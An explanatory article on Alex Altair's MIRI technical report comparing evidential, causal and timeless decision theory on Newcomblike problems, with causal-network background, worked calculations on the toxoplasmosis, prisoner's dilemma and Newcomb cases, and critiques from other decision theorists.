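# Alex Altair's comparison of causal, evidential and timeless decision theory

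## The report and its common framework for three decision theories

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose between actions when it is uncertain of the outcomes. Alex Altair's short technical report "A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems" presents two established theories, evidential decision theory (EDT) and causal decision theory (CDT), and a newer one, timeless decision theory (TDT), in the same notation. He argues that EDT and CDT each go wrong systematically on a certain family of problems, and that TDT gets those problems right.

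Altair wrote the report as a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the theory of safe AI. MIRI (2013) published it on its website on 19 April 2013. Luke Muehlhauser wrote in the announcement that MIRI might submit the paper to a journal later but did not want readers to wait two years for it. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) still cited it as a technical report, and Altair's text did not appear on the preprint server arXiv until 31 May 2023. Timeless decision theory came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, also of MIRI, who had set it out in a longer paper in 2010. MIRI recommended Altair's version as "more succinct and also more precise" and a good introduction for philosophers, computer scientists and mathematicians. MIRI still considered Yudkowsky's paper required reading for anyone who wanted to develop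 the theory, because that paper covers more ground.

### Newcomb's problem

The word "Newcomblike" in the title refers to a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick presented in 1969. An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and a closed one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take both boxes or only the closed one. A predictor has already forecast her choice. It put the million in the closed box if it forecast that she would take only that box, and otherwise left the box empty. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) stipulate that the predictor was correct in 99% of similar predictions. The predictor has now left, and the agent knows all of this.

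| | Predictor forecast "closed box only" | Predictor forecast "both boxes" |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes the closed box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Taking both boxes pays $1,000 more in either column. Decision theorists call this dominance, and it looks like a conclusive reason to take both. But the agent also knows that people who take both boxes nearly always find the closed one empty, while people who take only the closed box nearly always get a million dollars. If she weighs each payoff by its probability given her choice, taking one box has a much higher expected payoff. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains, Nozick's point was that two standard principles of rational choice, dominance and the maximisation of expected utility, lead to opposite choices here.

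Philosophers were still divided in 2020. In PhilPeople's *Survey Results* for that year, 39% of the 1,071 who answered the question accepted or leaned towards two boxes and 31% towards one, while many of the others chose some other answer. The 48 decision theorists among them were less divided, with 73% favouring two boxes and 21% favouring one.

A Newcomblike problem is any decision problem in which something that affects the payoff correlates with the agent's choice but is not caused by it. Such problems can arise without a predictor. One source is a medical condition that causes both a behaviour and a disease. Another is the prisoner's dilemma between two people who think alike, where each player's cooperation is evidence of the other's but does not influence it. Allan Gibbard, William Harper and David Lewis noticed in the 1970s that this dilemma poses a Newcomb problem for each player.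 Altair does his own calculations on a medical case and the prisoner's dilemma, and refers to Yudkowsky for Newcomb's problem itself.

### One formula for all three theories

Altair's equation 1.1 is the rule that EDT, CDT and TDT all follow:

choose the action *a* that maximises Σₒ U(o|a) P(o|a)

The sum runs over the possible outcomes *o*. P(o|a) is the probability of outcome *o* if the agent takes action *a*, and U(o|a) is the utility, or how much the agent values *o* together with *a*. The utility is conditioned on *a* because an outcome can be something outside the agent, such as another player's move, and its value to her also depends on what she did. For example, if the outcome in Newcomb's problem is the state of the closed box, a full box is worth $1,000,000 to an agent who takes it alone and $1,001,000 to an agent who takes both boxes.

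An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows why the probability of an outcome must depend on the action. A student reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass his exam or fail it, so he may as well not study. He has forgotten that studying changes his chance of passing. If a pass is worth 100 units of utility, studying takes away 10 units, and studying raises the chance of a pass from 40% to 90%, the formula gives 0.9 × 100 − 10 = 80 for studying and 0.4 × 100 = 40 for not studying. Supporters of all three theories would accept this analysis.

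The theories disagree about what "if the agent takes action *a*" should mean. If a coin of unknown bias lands heads, you should think heads somewhat more likely on the next toss, because the coin may favour heads. But the first result has no influence on the next, and turning the coin heads up by hand would not improve your chances. It makes no difference whether P(o|a) tracks evidence or influence in the student example, where the two coincide, but it does matter for the coin and in every Newcomblike problem, where they differ.

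Altair's central idea is to put the whole disagreement between the theories into the term P(o|a). Each theory starts from the same causal network, a diagram of what depends on what in the situation. It either alters the network in its own way or leaves it alone, then takes P(o|a) from the result and computes equation 1.1. The utilities and the rule of maximising stay the same, so if two theories recommend different actions, the difference must come from what they did to the network. This is an advantage over arguing from intuitions about Newcomb's problem, because one can point to the arrow that one theory keeps and another cuts.

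Glymour and Meek anticipated the idea in 1994. In *Conditioning and Intervening*, they argued from causal graphs that much of the quarrel between causal and evidential theorists was misplaced, and that it depended on whether one conditions on an event or on an action to bring the event about. As Stern restates their claim in *Decision and Intervention* (2019), an agent who maximises conditional expected utility will follow CDT's advice if she represents herself as intervening and EDT's if she does not. Altair's reference list does not include their paper. Unlike them, he includes a third way of altering the network. Yudkowsky and Soares later built their own comparison on the same plan, with one expected-utility formula and three ways of constructing the hypothetical situation in which the agent does *a*. They borrow the philosopher James Joyce's view that decision theories disagree about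 "the epistemic perspective from which actions are to be evaluated" and do not offer rival accounts of value.

Causal decision theorists have formulated their theory in several other ways. Gibbard and Harper used the probability of conditionals such as "if I were to take one box, the closed box would be full". Lewis averaged over hypotheses about how the things the agent cares about depend causally on her acts. These versions give the same recommendations wherever their background assumptions hold, including in Newcomb's problem, so Altair loses little by choosing graphs.

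### Causal Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network has one node for each variable and arrows between some of the nodes, with no way to follow the arrows round in a circle. The parents of a node are the nodes with arrows into it. Each node comes with a table that gives the probability of its values for every combination of its parents' values, and the probability of a complete state of affairs is the product of the entries:

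P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × P(x₂ | parents of x₂) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ)

Altair explains this with a network of five variables, x₁ to x₅, and writes out the product formula for them in equation 2.3. The variable x₃ has no parents, so its factor is P(x₃). Both x₂ and x₃ have arrows into x₅, which makes x₅ their common effect.

Since Altair's variables stand for nothing in particular, it helps to have a concrete network beside them. Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who did most to develop these methods, likes to use one that also has five variables. In the version that Pearl (2014), in *Graphical Models for Probabilistic and Causal Reasoning*, sets out, the season influences whether it rains and whether the sprinkler is on, rain and sprinkler each influence whether the pavement is wet, and a wet pavement may be slippery. The product is

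P(season) × P(rain | season) × P(sprinkler | season) × P(wet | rain, sprinkler) × P(slippery | wet)

Missing arrows are as informative as the ones drawn. No arrow runs from season to slipperiness, because the season affects how slippery the pavement is only through rain, the sprinkler and wetness.

So far, the arrows need not follow causes. A network with an arrow from fire to smoke can represent exactly the same probabilities as one with an arrow from smoke to fire. But putting out the fire will stop the smoke, while clearing the smoke will not put out the fire. Pearl (2019), in *Probabilistic Reasoning*, uses this pair of networks to explain why a causal Bayesian network has arrows only from cause to effect. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) accordingly has separate diagrams of Newcomb's problem, one as a plain Bayesian network and one as a causal network.

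### Screening off, and two slips in the example

One variable screens off a second from a third if, once you know the first, learning the third gives you no more information about the second. In symbols, C screens off A from B when P(A | B, C) = P(A | C). The term comes from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, who, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach’s Common Cause Principle*, was concerned with causes that explain a correlation between their effects. In the pavement network, the season screens off rain from the sprinkler. A running sprinkler is evidence of a dry season and so of no rain, but if you already know the season, it gives you no further evidence about rain. Wetness likewise screens off slipperiness from rain, because the only path from rain to slipperiness goes through wetness.

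A common effect behaves in the opposite way. artint.info's *Probabilistic Causal Models* calls the arrangement A → B ← C a collider. A and C are independent until someone observes B or anything downstream of it, which makes them dependent.

Here Altair's text slips. He writes that x₅ screens off x₃ from x₂, but by his own equation 2.3 x₅ is their common effect. Suppose x₂ and x₃ are two fair coins and x₅ is true when at least one of them shows heads. Before you learn anything, x₃ has a probability of 1/2 of being heads, and x₂ is no guide to it. Now you learn that x₅ is true. Three equally likely combinations remain, and x₃ is heads in two of them, so its probability is 2/3. If you then learn that x₂ is tails, x₃ must be heads; if you learn that x₂ is heads, x₃ drops back to 1/2. Knowledge of x₅ has created a dependence where there was none. (For a few special choices of the probabilities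 the dependence vanishes, but the graph gives no reason to expect that.)

The other slip is that Altair says P(x₃ | x₁x₄) cannot be simplified, when it equals P(x₃). In equation 2.3, x₃ appears only in its own factor and the factor for x₅. Summing over x₂ and x₅ gives the joint probability of x₁, x₃ and x₄. The factor for x₅ sums to 1, which leaves P(x₃) multiplied by an expression that does not contain x₃. So x₃ is independent of x₁ and x₄ as long as x₅ is unknown.

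Neither mistake damages the argument, because Altair's later calculations use other networks. But they are awkward in a paper meant as a precise introduction, and a newcomer who relied on this passage would get screening off backwards.

### Observing and intervening

An intervention sets a variable's value from outside the system. This removes the arrows into the variable's node from the graph and the variable's factor from the product formula. The other factors stay the same.

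The pavement network can be used to calculate how intervening differs from observing. Suppose half the year is dry season and half is wet. Rain has a probability of 0.1 on a dry-season day and 0.7 on a wet-season day, and the sprinkler runs with a probability of 0.8 in the dry season and 0.2 in the wet. Without further information, the chance of rain is 0.4. If you notice that the sprinkler is on, the probability that it is the dry season rises to 0.8, and the chance of rain falls to 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.22. If you instead turn on the sprinkler yourself, you learn nothing about the season, and the chance of rain is still 0.4. Your act changes only what is downstream of the sprinkler, which is whether the pavement is wet and slippery. Pearl calls this the difference between seeing and doing, and writes the intervention as do(sprinkler = on) to distinguish it from observing that the sprinkler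 is on.

Altair's network shows when the difference between observing and intervening matters. Observing x₅ gives information about x₂ and x₃, but setting x₅ by intervention does not. For x₃, observing and intervening are equivalent, because x₃ has no parents and so an intervention has no links to cut. Likewise, if nothing else in the network influences an agent's action, it makes no difference whether she treats it as an observation or an intervention. Newcomblike problems are hard because something influences both her action and the payoff.

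Altair turns a network into a decision problem by designating one node as the decision node, whose possible values are the agent's possible actions. EDT leaves the network unchanged and conditions on the action, as though the agent had observed herself taking it. CDT cuts the arrows into the node for the physical act and sets the action there, so that only things downstream of the act can change. TDT adds nodes for the outputs of computations, including the agent's own decision computation, and then intervenes on the node for the output of that decision computation.

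All three theories take the network, its probabilities, the utilities and the list of actions as given. EDT does not depend on the direction of the arrows, since any network with the same joint probabilities yields the same conditional ones. CDT and TDT need the causal structure to be right, and Altair lists as an open problem how an agent could derive such a graph from data, with itself in it as a decider. The probabilities are also a problem, because a network with a node for the agent's decision must already contain some probability for what the agent will do. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that consistent beliefs of this kind may be hard to construct. Their version of EDT ignores any action to which the agent gives probability zero, since it cannot condition on an event with probability zero.

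## The cases against evidential and causal decision theory

Altair's counterexample to EDT concerns *Toxoplasma gondii*, a parasite that lives mainly in cats and that many people carry. Infected rats lose some of their fear of cats, and some people have speculated that the parasite also draws humans to cats. Altair does not claim that the medical details are accurate. He imagines an agent who believes that the parasite makes people more likely to adore cats and more likely to fall ill, but that adoring cats does not affect anyone's health. She would get a little pleasure from adoring cats and must decide whether to do so.

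In the version of this story that philosophers usually tell, a lesion causes both smoking and cancer. Altair changed the example because readers know that smoking does cause cancer, which interferes with their intuitions.

Write C for adoring cats and N for the illness. The pleasure is worth s and the illness costs B, which is much larger. An EDT agent takes the probabilities of illness conditional on each action, so the expected utilities are

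E(C) = P(N|C)(s − B) + P(¬N|C)s = s − P(N|C)B

E(¬C) = −P(N|¬C)B

and she adores cats only if

s/B > P(N|C) − P(N|¬C).

The right-hand side is the difference in illness rates between people who adore cats and people who don't. Suppose B = 100, s = 1, and 20% of cat-lovers fall ill compared with 10% of everyone else. Then s/B is 0.01 and the difference is 0.10, so the EDT agent abstains.

A CDT agent cuts the arrow from the parasite to her own choice, so the probability of illness is P(N) whatever she does. If half of people adore cats, P(N) = 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.15. Adoring cats has expected utility s − P(N)B and abstaining has −P(N)B, so adoring cats is better by s for any value of P(N).

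| | Adore cats | Abstain | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | −19 | −10 | Abstain |
| CDT | −14 | −15 | Adore cats |

Altair thinks CDT is clearly right here, since the agent either already has the parasite or doesn't. It bothers him that EDT sets any threshold at all. If the pleasure were worth 11, the EDT agent would adore cats too (−9 against −10), but she would still be weighing the pleasure against a risk that her choice cannot change.

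Altair's problem has the agent decide whether to adore cats, which is an odd thing to decide. In *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, Everitt, Leike and Hutter adapt the problem by giving the agent a kitten and asking whether she should pet it. This separates liking the kitten from the act of petting it, so a defender of EDT can reply that the agent may notice she likes the kitten before she decides whether to pet it.

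### The tickle defence

The philosopher Ellery Eells developed this reply, known as the tickle defence, in the early 1980s. Altair leaves it out, although Yudkowsky had discussed it in *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010). The parasite presumably gets people to pet kittens by making them want to. An agent who feels that want (the "tickle") already has evidence of the parasite, and petting the kitten gives her no more, because her inclination screens off the act from the parasite.

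For example, suppose half of people feel drawn to kittens, and 90% of them pet one when they get the chance, compared with 10% of the others. Suppose also that 21.25% of the first group fall ill, and 8.75% of the second. Then 20% of petters and 10% of non-petters fall ill, as before. But the agent knows which group she is in. If she feels drawn to the kitten, petting it is worth 1 − 21.25 = −20.25 and leaving it alone −21.25. If she doesn't, the figures are −7.75 and −8.75. Either way, EDT now recommends petting the kitten, by the same margin of 1 as CDT.

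The defence is a problem for anyone who likes EDT because it recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem. As Yudkowsky points out, Eells thought the same reasoning would lead an EDT agent to take both boxes.

It also rests on two assumptions, which Schwarz (2021) sets out in *Realistic Newcomb Problems* while discussing a book by Arif Ahmed, a defender of EDT. The first is that the hidden cause works through a desire. Bas van Fraassen suggested a case in which it instead affects whether an intention to smoke leads to smoking. Ahmed replies that the agent's real options are then to try to smoke or not, and that trying is no evidence of the cause. Schwarz accepts this. The second assumption, that the agent knows her own desires, worries him more. She could choose what is best given her beliefs and desires, as decision theory requires, without being able to report them.

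Eells answered that an agent who lacks introspection can treat her tentative decision as evidence, reconsider, and repeat this until her decision settles. Yudkowsky objects that nothing guarantees it will settle. Schwarz offers a case in which the agent can't get the evidence. A gene causes cancer and also a desire to smoke so strong that carriers would rather smoke and have cancer than do neither. The agent lacks the gene but doesn't know it, and would slightly enjoy smoking. Since everyone with the gene smokes, refraining would be excellent news, so EDT tells her to refrain. Schwarz is not entirely sure that his case is coherent.

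Yudkowsky and Soares, who are critics of EDT, concede that the smoking problem is unfair to EDT and recommend that philosophers abandon the problem. If the agent lived among people who followed EDT, none of them would smoke, so smoking would not correlate with the lesion. For the correlation to hold, she has to live among people who decide differently from her, and she has to be unaware of both this difference and her own desires. The same objection applies to Altair's cat problem, his only worked example against EDT.

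### Evidential Blackmail

A year after Altair's report, *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) gave a better example, in which an artificial agent has made a fortune on the stock market. There is a rumour that a scandal may force out the chief executive of a company the agent has invested in. The agent thinks the rumour has a 0.4% chance of being true, and would lose $150 million if it were.

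An AI researcher with a reputation for honesty has the agent's source code and can predict its behaviour perfectly. She finds out whether there is a scandal and predicts whether the agent would pay her $100 million if it received a certain message. She sends the message only if there is no scandal and the agent will pay, or if there is a scandal and the agent will not pay. The message explains all this and asks for the money, but does not reveal which of the two is the case.

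If the message arrives, an agent that pays loses $100 million and there is no scandal, while an agent that refuses has a scandal and loses $150 million. An EDT agent therefore pays. A CDT agent holds the probability of a scandal fixed, because paying does not prevent one. Paying would only lose it $100 million, so it refuses.

The EDT agent's policy of paying loses far more on average than refusing would. An agent that would pay gets the message whenever there is no scandal, which is 99.6% of the time, so its expected loss is 0.996 × $100 million + 0.004 × $150 million = $100.2 million. An agent that would refuse gets the message only if there is a scandal, so its expected loss is 0.004 × $150 million = $0.6 million.

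In the kitten problem, the correlation came from a common cause, and the agent could screen it off by noticing what she wanted. In the blackmail problem, it comes from a common effect, the message, which depends on both the scandal and what the agent will do. Once the message has come, refusing is a sure sign of a scandal, however well the agent knows its own mind. Yudkowsky and Soares, who replace the scandal with a termite infestation, add that an EDT agent would refuse only if it gave paying a probability of zero, in which case it could not consider paying at all.

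### Causal decision theory in the prisoner's dilemma

Against CDT, Altair uses the prisoner's dilemma, played once by two people who cannot communicate and who each care only about their own payoff. With utilities from 1 to 4, the agent's payoffs are:

| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3 | 1 |
| Agent defects | 4 | 2 |

In Altair's network, a node for common causes has arrows to both players' decisions. Perhaps both studied decision theory at college, or someone briefed them both before the game. CDT cuts the arrow into the agent's own decision, which leaves some fixed probability p that the opponent cooperates:

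E(cooperate) = 3p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 2p

E(defect) = 4p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 2p

Defecting is better by 1 at every value of p. With other payoffs in the same order, the margin can vary with p, but it is always positive. So a CDT agent always defects. If her opponent also follows CDT, they get 2 each instead of the 3 each they would have got by cooperating.

Soares and Fallenstein sharpen the example by making the players identical deterministic programs. Both programs always act the same way, but CDT compares the options as though one program's action could change while the other's stayed the same. They grant that CDT gives good advice to someone who can alter one program after the copying and before the game, since she should make it defect. But someone writing a program that will play its own copy should make it cooperate.

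Altair doesn't calculate what EDT would do. He explains that EDT could not reach a decision without explicit probabilities over the possible common causes, whereas CDT can because defecting is better at every p. Let r be the probability that the opponent does the same as the agent, whichever she chooses. Then cooperating is worth 3r + 1(1 − r) = 1 + 2r, and defecting is worth 2r + 4(1 − r) = 4 − 2r, so an EDT agent cooperates if r is above 3/4. At r = 0.9, cooperating is worth 2.8 and defecting 2.2. Against an exact copy, the values are 3 and 2, so she cooperates, as Altair wants. The lack of an answer for EDT is therefore due to a gap in the description of the game and doesn't count against the theory, especially as TDT's answer also depends on how alike the players are.

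### What makes an answer correct

Many decision theorists would deny that CDT has failed here, because they think it rational to defect even against a perfect copy of oneself. Altair's abstract claims that TDT "consistently wins", and his second footnote defines a correct result as one that maximises expected utility, "judged in part by our intuition". Expected utility can't decide between the theories, because all three maximise it in their own way, so the decision is left to intuition. Altair's intuition about the cats is that the agent's choice cannot affect whether she has the parasite. But a prisoner's choice cannot affect what the other prisoner does either, which is why causal theorists conclude that she should defect.

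In *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, Everitt, Leike and Hutter try to avoid relying on intuition. They write that what counts is "whether you win", which means getting the most utility. By this test, they fault EDT for its choice about the kitten and CDT for its choice in Newcomb's problem. But the test needs a comparison group. In the example above, people who adore cats average −19 and those who abstain average −10, so abstaining wins if we simply look at who is better off.

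Adoring cats does better only if we compare the followers of one theory with the followers of another and assume that the parasite is equally common in both groups. If 15% of each group is ill, the CDT agents average −14 and the EDT agents −15. Yudkowsky and Soares compare theories this way, by the average utility an agent could expect from facing the problem repeatedly. The choice of group also matters for the blackmail. Refusing is far cheaper as a policy, but among agents that have received the message, those that pay lose $100 million and those that refuse lose $150 million.

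Causal theorists accept that people who take one box, or who cooperate with their twins, tend to end up richer, but they deny that this makes the choice rational. Whatever the twin does, the agent would have got 1 more by defecting. The matching argument for Newcomb's problem is that everyone who took one box left $1,000 behind. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) discusses this argument under the name "You could have done better". On this view, one-boxers end up richer because they were offered more. Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, defends CDT by distinguishing doing well because of one's opportunities from doing well because of one's decisions.

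The causal theorist therefore concludes that Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality. Yudkowsky compares this to being offered a million dollars to believe that the sky is green, a belief that would be profitable but false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that a causal theorist can even agree that it is rational to turn yourself into a one-boxer in advance, while maintaining that taking one box is irrational when the time comes.

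Lewis (1981) argued in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* that a predictor could not discredit EDT in the same way, by openly rewarding choices that are irrational by EDT's standards. Once the predictor convincingly announces the reward, making the choice becomes good news, and EDT recommends it. But Wells constructs a different problem and argues that the complaint about riches does count against EDT there.

*On Functional Decision Theory* (Schwarz 2018) raises the objection against Yudkowsky and Soares, whose paper Schwarz had refereed for a journal. Suppose a blackmailer will ruin you unless you make a single payment of $1. People known to refuse may attract fewer blackmailers, but you are already being blackmailed, and you will do better if you pay. Schwarz agrees that an engineer designing an agent should think about which problems its character will attract. But if someone were out to punish the followers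 of a particular theory, the engineer should avoid that theory however good its advice, so doing well because of the problems your character attracts doesn't show that your choice is rational.

He can also get cooperation by making each twin care about the other's payoff as much as her own. Cooperating in Altair's game is then worth 6 or 5 and defecting 5 or 4, so CDT itself recommends cooperating. This is sensible advice for an engineer, but it changes the problem, because Altair stipulates that the players are selfish.

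Yudkowsky and Soares agree that no theory can be expected to do well against someone who punishes people for following it. They imagine "alphabetical decision theory", which picks the action that comes first alphabetically and would look excellent if a predictor rewarded only the people who used it. They argue that Newcomb's predictor, by contrast, responds only to the choice it expects, however the agent arrives at it, so anyone who predictably takes one box gets the million. Yudkowsky had made a similar point with Derek Parfit's story of a traveller stranded in the desert. Rescuing him would cost a selfish driver $20 in food and petrol, and the driver will do it only if he expects to be paid $100 afterwards. The driver isn't rewarding irrationality, because his decision depends only on whether he expects to be paid.

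They also have a reason for treating the parasite differently from the predictor, which Altair's appeal to intuition does not supply. If a CDT agent could bind herself to take one box before the predictor made its forecast, she would do so, because her commitment would cause the predictor to fill the box. She would not bind herself never to pet kittens, because she would lose the pleasure without changing whether she has the parasite. The two problems therefore differ even by CDT's own standards.

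How widely this argument applies depends on how the predictor works. *When to take one box, when to take two* argues for taking both boxes when the forecast comes from statistics about categories of people. Such a predictor is more like the parasite than a twin, because it responds to the agent's category rather than the agent's own reasoning.

The remaining dispute is about what makes a problem a fair test. Yudkowsky and Soares call a problem fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in that problem. Schwarz asks what "depends" means. If it means evidential dependence, EDT will often come out best. If it means causal dependence, Newcomb's problem is not fair, because the payoff also depends on what is already in the box, which the agent cannot control. Yudkowsky and Soares admit they have no precise definition of fairness. Their example is a game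 that punishes anyone who makes the same choice as a copy of their favoured agent. That agent must always lose, although the game responds only to what the players do.

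## Logical nodes and how timeless decision theory uses them

If the other prisoner is a copy of the agent, their choices will match even though neither choice influences the other. A network of physical causes has no obvious place for this connection. TDT adds a place for it, which Altair introduces with an example that involves no decision.

### Two ancient calculators

Mayan engineers who want to build stable pyramids devise a system of cords and pegs for multiplying long numbers. Meanwhile, cartographers in Song Dynasty China automate the abacus. The two civilisations have had no contact for thousands of years. Both groups happen to enter the factors 758439 and 990452 into their machines, and both machines multiply them correctly.

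Suppose you haven't worked out the product, and you think its third digit is as likely to be even as odd. If the Chinese machine shows an odd third digit, how likely is the Mayan machine to show an even one? The answer is plainly zero. But in a network of physical causes, the two outputs are separate nodes with no arrow between them and no common parent, so they are independent:

P(Maya even | China odd) = P(Maya even) = 0.5

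Perhaps the network has left out a physical cause. The machines do have something in common, since both are in a state that implements multiplication. Altair therefore tries a node *c* for any physical correlation between them, with arrows to the machines' states s₁ and s₂, each of which has an arrow to that machine's output, o₁ or o₂. The outputs can now correlate, but only while the states are unknown. The product formula gives

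P(o₁, o₂, s₁, s₂) = P(o₁|s₁) P(o₂|s₂) Σ P(s₁|c) P(s₂|c) P(c)

where the sum runs over the values of *c* and equals P(s₁, s₂). Dividing by P(s₁, s₂) leaves

P(o₁, o₂ | s₁, s₂) = P(o₁|s₁) P(o₂|s₂)

So if you inspect both machines and confirm that they are set to multiply the same numbers, the outputs become independent again and the probability goes back to 0.5, even though this is when you have the best reason to expect the same digits.

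Altair adapted the example from Yudkowsky, who uses bets to show how bad this mistake is. In Yudkowsky's version, calculators in Mongolia and on Neptune both compute 678 × 987, and you know only that the answer is either 669186 or 669168. One ticket pays $100 if Mongolia shows 669186 and Neptune shows 669168. It can never pay, but if you treated the outputs as independent, you would give it a 25% chance of paying and value it at $25. Another ticket costs $2 and pays $2.10 if Mongolia shows 669186 or Neptune shows 669168. It always pays, but you would give it a 75% chance, value it at about $1.58 and turn it down.

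The solution is to add a node for the product itself, with an arrow to each machine's output. This is a logical node, which represents uncertainty about the result of a fixed computation. When you see an odd digit on the Chinese machine, you infer that the product's third digit is odd and that the Mayan machine will therefore show an odd digit too. Altair keeps the two outputs as separate nodes because one machine might have a faulty carrying mechanism. If each machine independently showed the right parity 99% of the time, the probability of an even digit on one given an odd digit on the other would be 2 × 0.99 × 0.01, or about 2%.

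The product is 751,197,424,428, so the third digit from the left is 1. The node represents ignorance of arithmetic, not chance in the world, so anyone who knows the digit doesn't need it. Some statisticians would refuse to assign a probability to a fixed number. Yudkowsky replies that people must act on this kind of ignorance too, and the expected-utility formula needs a probability for it. He claims only that, for purposes of inference, uncertainty about a computation behaves like uncertainty about a common cause. He says that using the node doesn't commit him to the view that an abstract product physically moves the pegs.

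### The procedure

TDT treats a decision as the result of a computation too. Given a causal network, a TDT agent does the following:

1. Find the nodes whose values are the results of computations.
2. Group together the nodes that carry out the same computation.
3. Give each group a logical node as a parent, with a probability for each possible result.
4. Pick out the logical node for the agent's own decision computation in this situation, and make it the decision node.
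5. Set that node to each possible action in turn, as in a CDT intervention, and choose the action that maximises equation 1.1.

Yudkowsky distinguishes a computation, which has a single output, from an algorithm, which can give different outputs for different inputs. For example, multiplication is an algorithm, and 758439 × 990452 is a computation. Two TDT agents who face unrelated problems run the same algorithm but carry out different computations, so their choices need not match. Two TDT agents in a symmetrical prisoner's dilemma face the same problem with the names exchanged, so they can share a logical node.

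Altair describes logical nodes as an addendum to CDT, because the last step applies CDT's method to a different node. But a logical node usually has no parents, so intervening on it is the same as observing it. A TDT agent therefore expects the same results from her choice that an onlooker would infer from it. Yudkowsky endorses this. He describes a causal theorist who has watched Newcomb's predictor get a thousand games right. When another player takes one box, the theorist confidently infers that it is full, but when his own turn comes, he deletes the connection between the choice and the box's contents. Yudkowsky asks why he should be a special case. A causal theorist would answer that he is now choosing, not predicting, so this argument is unlikely to convert him.

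### Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma

Altair's TDT network for the prisoner's dilemma has a logical node for TDT's output, with arrows to both players' decisions. A second node, "Not TDT", represents the other ways the opponent might decide and has an arrow only to the opponent's decision. Altair writes the expected utilities in general form and says they can't be simplified further without more information.

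A small model supplies the information. Let the opponent run TDT with probability *t*. Otherwise he cooperates with probability *c*, whatever the agent does. With the utilities from 1 to 4 used before, a TDT agent calculates

E(cooperate) = 3t + (1 − t)[3c + 1(1 − c)] = 3t + (1 − t)(1 + 2c)

E(defect) = 2t + (1 − t)[4c + 2(1 − c)] = 2t + (1 − t)(2 + 2c)

Subtracting the second from the first leaves t − (1 − t) = 2t − 1, so cooperation is better exactly when *t* is above 1/2. Against a TDT opponent, the agent gets 3 by cooperating and 2 by defecting. The value of *c* makes no difference because she gains 1 by defecting against anyone else, whether he cooperates or not.

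The threshold depends on the stakes. In the version Yudkowsky and Soares use, each player gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect, while a lone defector gets $1,001,000 and the other player gets nothing. By cooperating rather than defecting, a TDT agent gains $999,000 against a TDT opponent and loses $1,000 against anyone else, so she cooperates if there is more than a 0.1% chance that her opponent runs TDT.

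Altair suggests that an agent can often reasonably put the probability that her opponent cooperates, given that she does, above 0.5. That alone doesn't justify cooperating. Suppose the opponent cooperates with probability 0.6 if she cooperates and 0.4 if she defects. Then cooperating is worth 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 1 = 2.2, and defecting is worth 0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 2 = 2.8. For cooperating to be the better choice with these utilities, the first probability must exceed the second by more than 0.5, and here it does so by only 0.2. Altair's formal condition is much stronger than his remark. It requires the opponent's choice to match the agent's almost certainly, which is more than enough to justify cooperating.

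If the agent knows that her opponent runs TDT, *t* is 1, so she cooperates and gets 3 instead of 2. If she knows that he always cooperates, *t* is 0 and *c* is 1, so she defects and gets 4 instead of 3. TDT therefore does not recommend cooperating with everyone who cooperates.

Altair uses the second case to distinguish TDT from some computer programs that play the dilemma after reading each other's source code. Vladimir Slepnev had shown that a program that cooperates if and only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate does cooperate with itself, given enough time to search for proofs. But it also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, which Altair considers wasteful.

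### Newcomb's problem

In Yudkowsky's version of Newcomb's problem, Andy runs as software on a computer. The predictor copies him at 7 a.m., runs the copy to see what it chooses, and fills or empties the box accordingly. Andy makes his own choice at 8 a.m. His state at 7 a.m. is a common physical cause of both choices. But as with the calculators, someone who knew that state completely could still be unsure what Andy will choose while expecting the copy to choose the same. A logical node for Andy's decision, with arrows to both choices, represents this correlation.

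A real predictor might have only a rough model of Andy. For example, it might simulate him in rooms with differently coloured walls and find that 999 in 1,000 simulations take one box. Yudkowsky handles such cases by drawing an arrow from the logical node to the prediction and attaching a probability of error. He admits that this is somewhat ad hoc.

With a 99% accurate predictor, setting the logical node to each option gives

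E(one box) = 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000

E(two boxes) = 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

so a TDT agent takes one box. Yudkowsky and Soares get the same two figures for their own theory. An EDT agent who conditions on her act, and who isn't already certain what she will do, gets them as well. (Their paper gives her $999,000 for one box, but this is a slip.) A CDT agent holds fixed the probability *p* that the closed box is full. One box is then worth $1,000,000*p* and two boxes $1,000,000*p* + $1,000, so taking both is better by $1,000 for every *p*.

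Under TDT, taking one box has the higher expected utility if the predictor is more than 50.05% accurate, provided that this accuracy comes from modelling the agent's decision computation and not from facts about her that merely correlate with her choice.

### Does timeless decision theory consistently win?

The table gives each theory's choice in the three problems. Altair calculates the entries marked with an asterisk, and the others follow from the same rules.

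| | Toxoplasmosis | Prisoner's dilemma, opponent probably runs TDT | Newcomb's problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | Abstain* | Cooperate | One box |
| CDT | Adore cats* | Defect* | Two boxes |
| TDT | Adore cats | Cooperate* | One box |

The prisoner's dilemma column assumes that *t* is above 1/2 and that an EDT agent's choice predicts her opponent's as well as a TDT agent's choice would.

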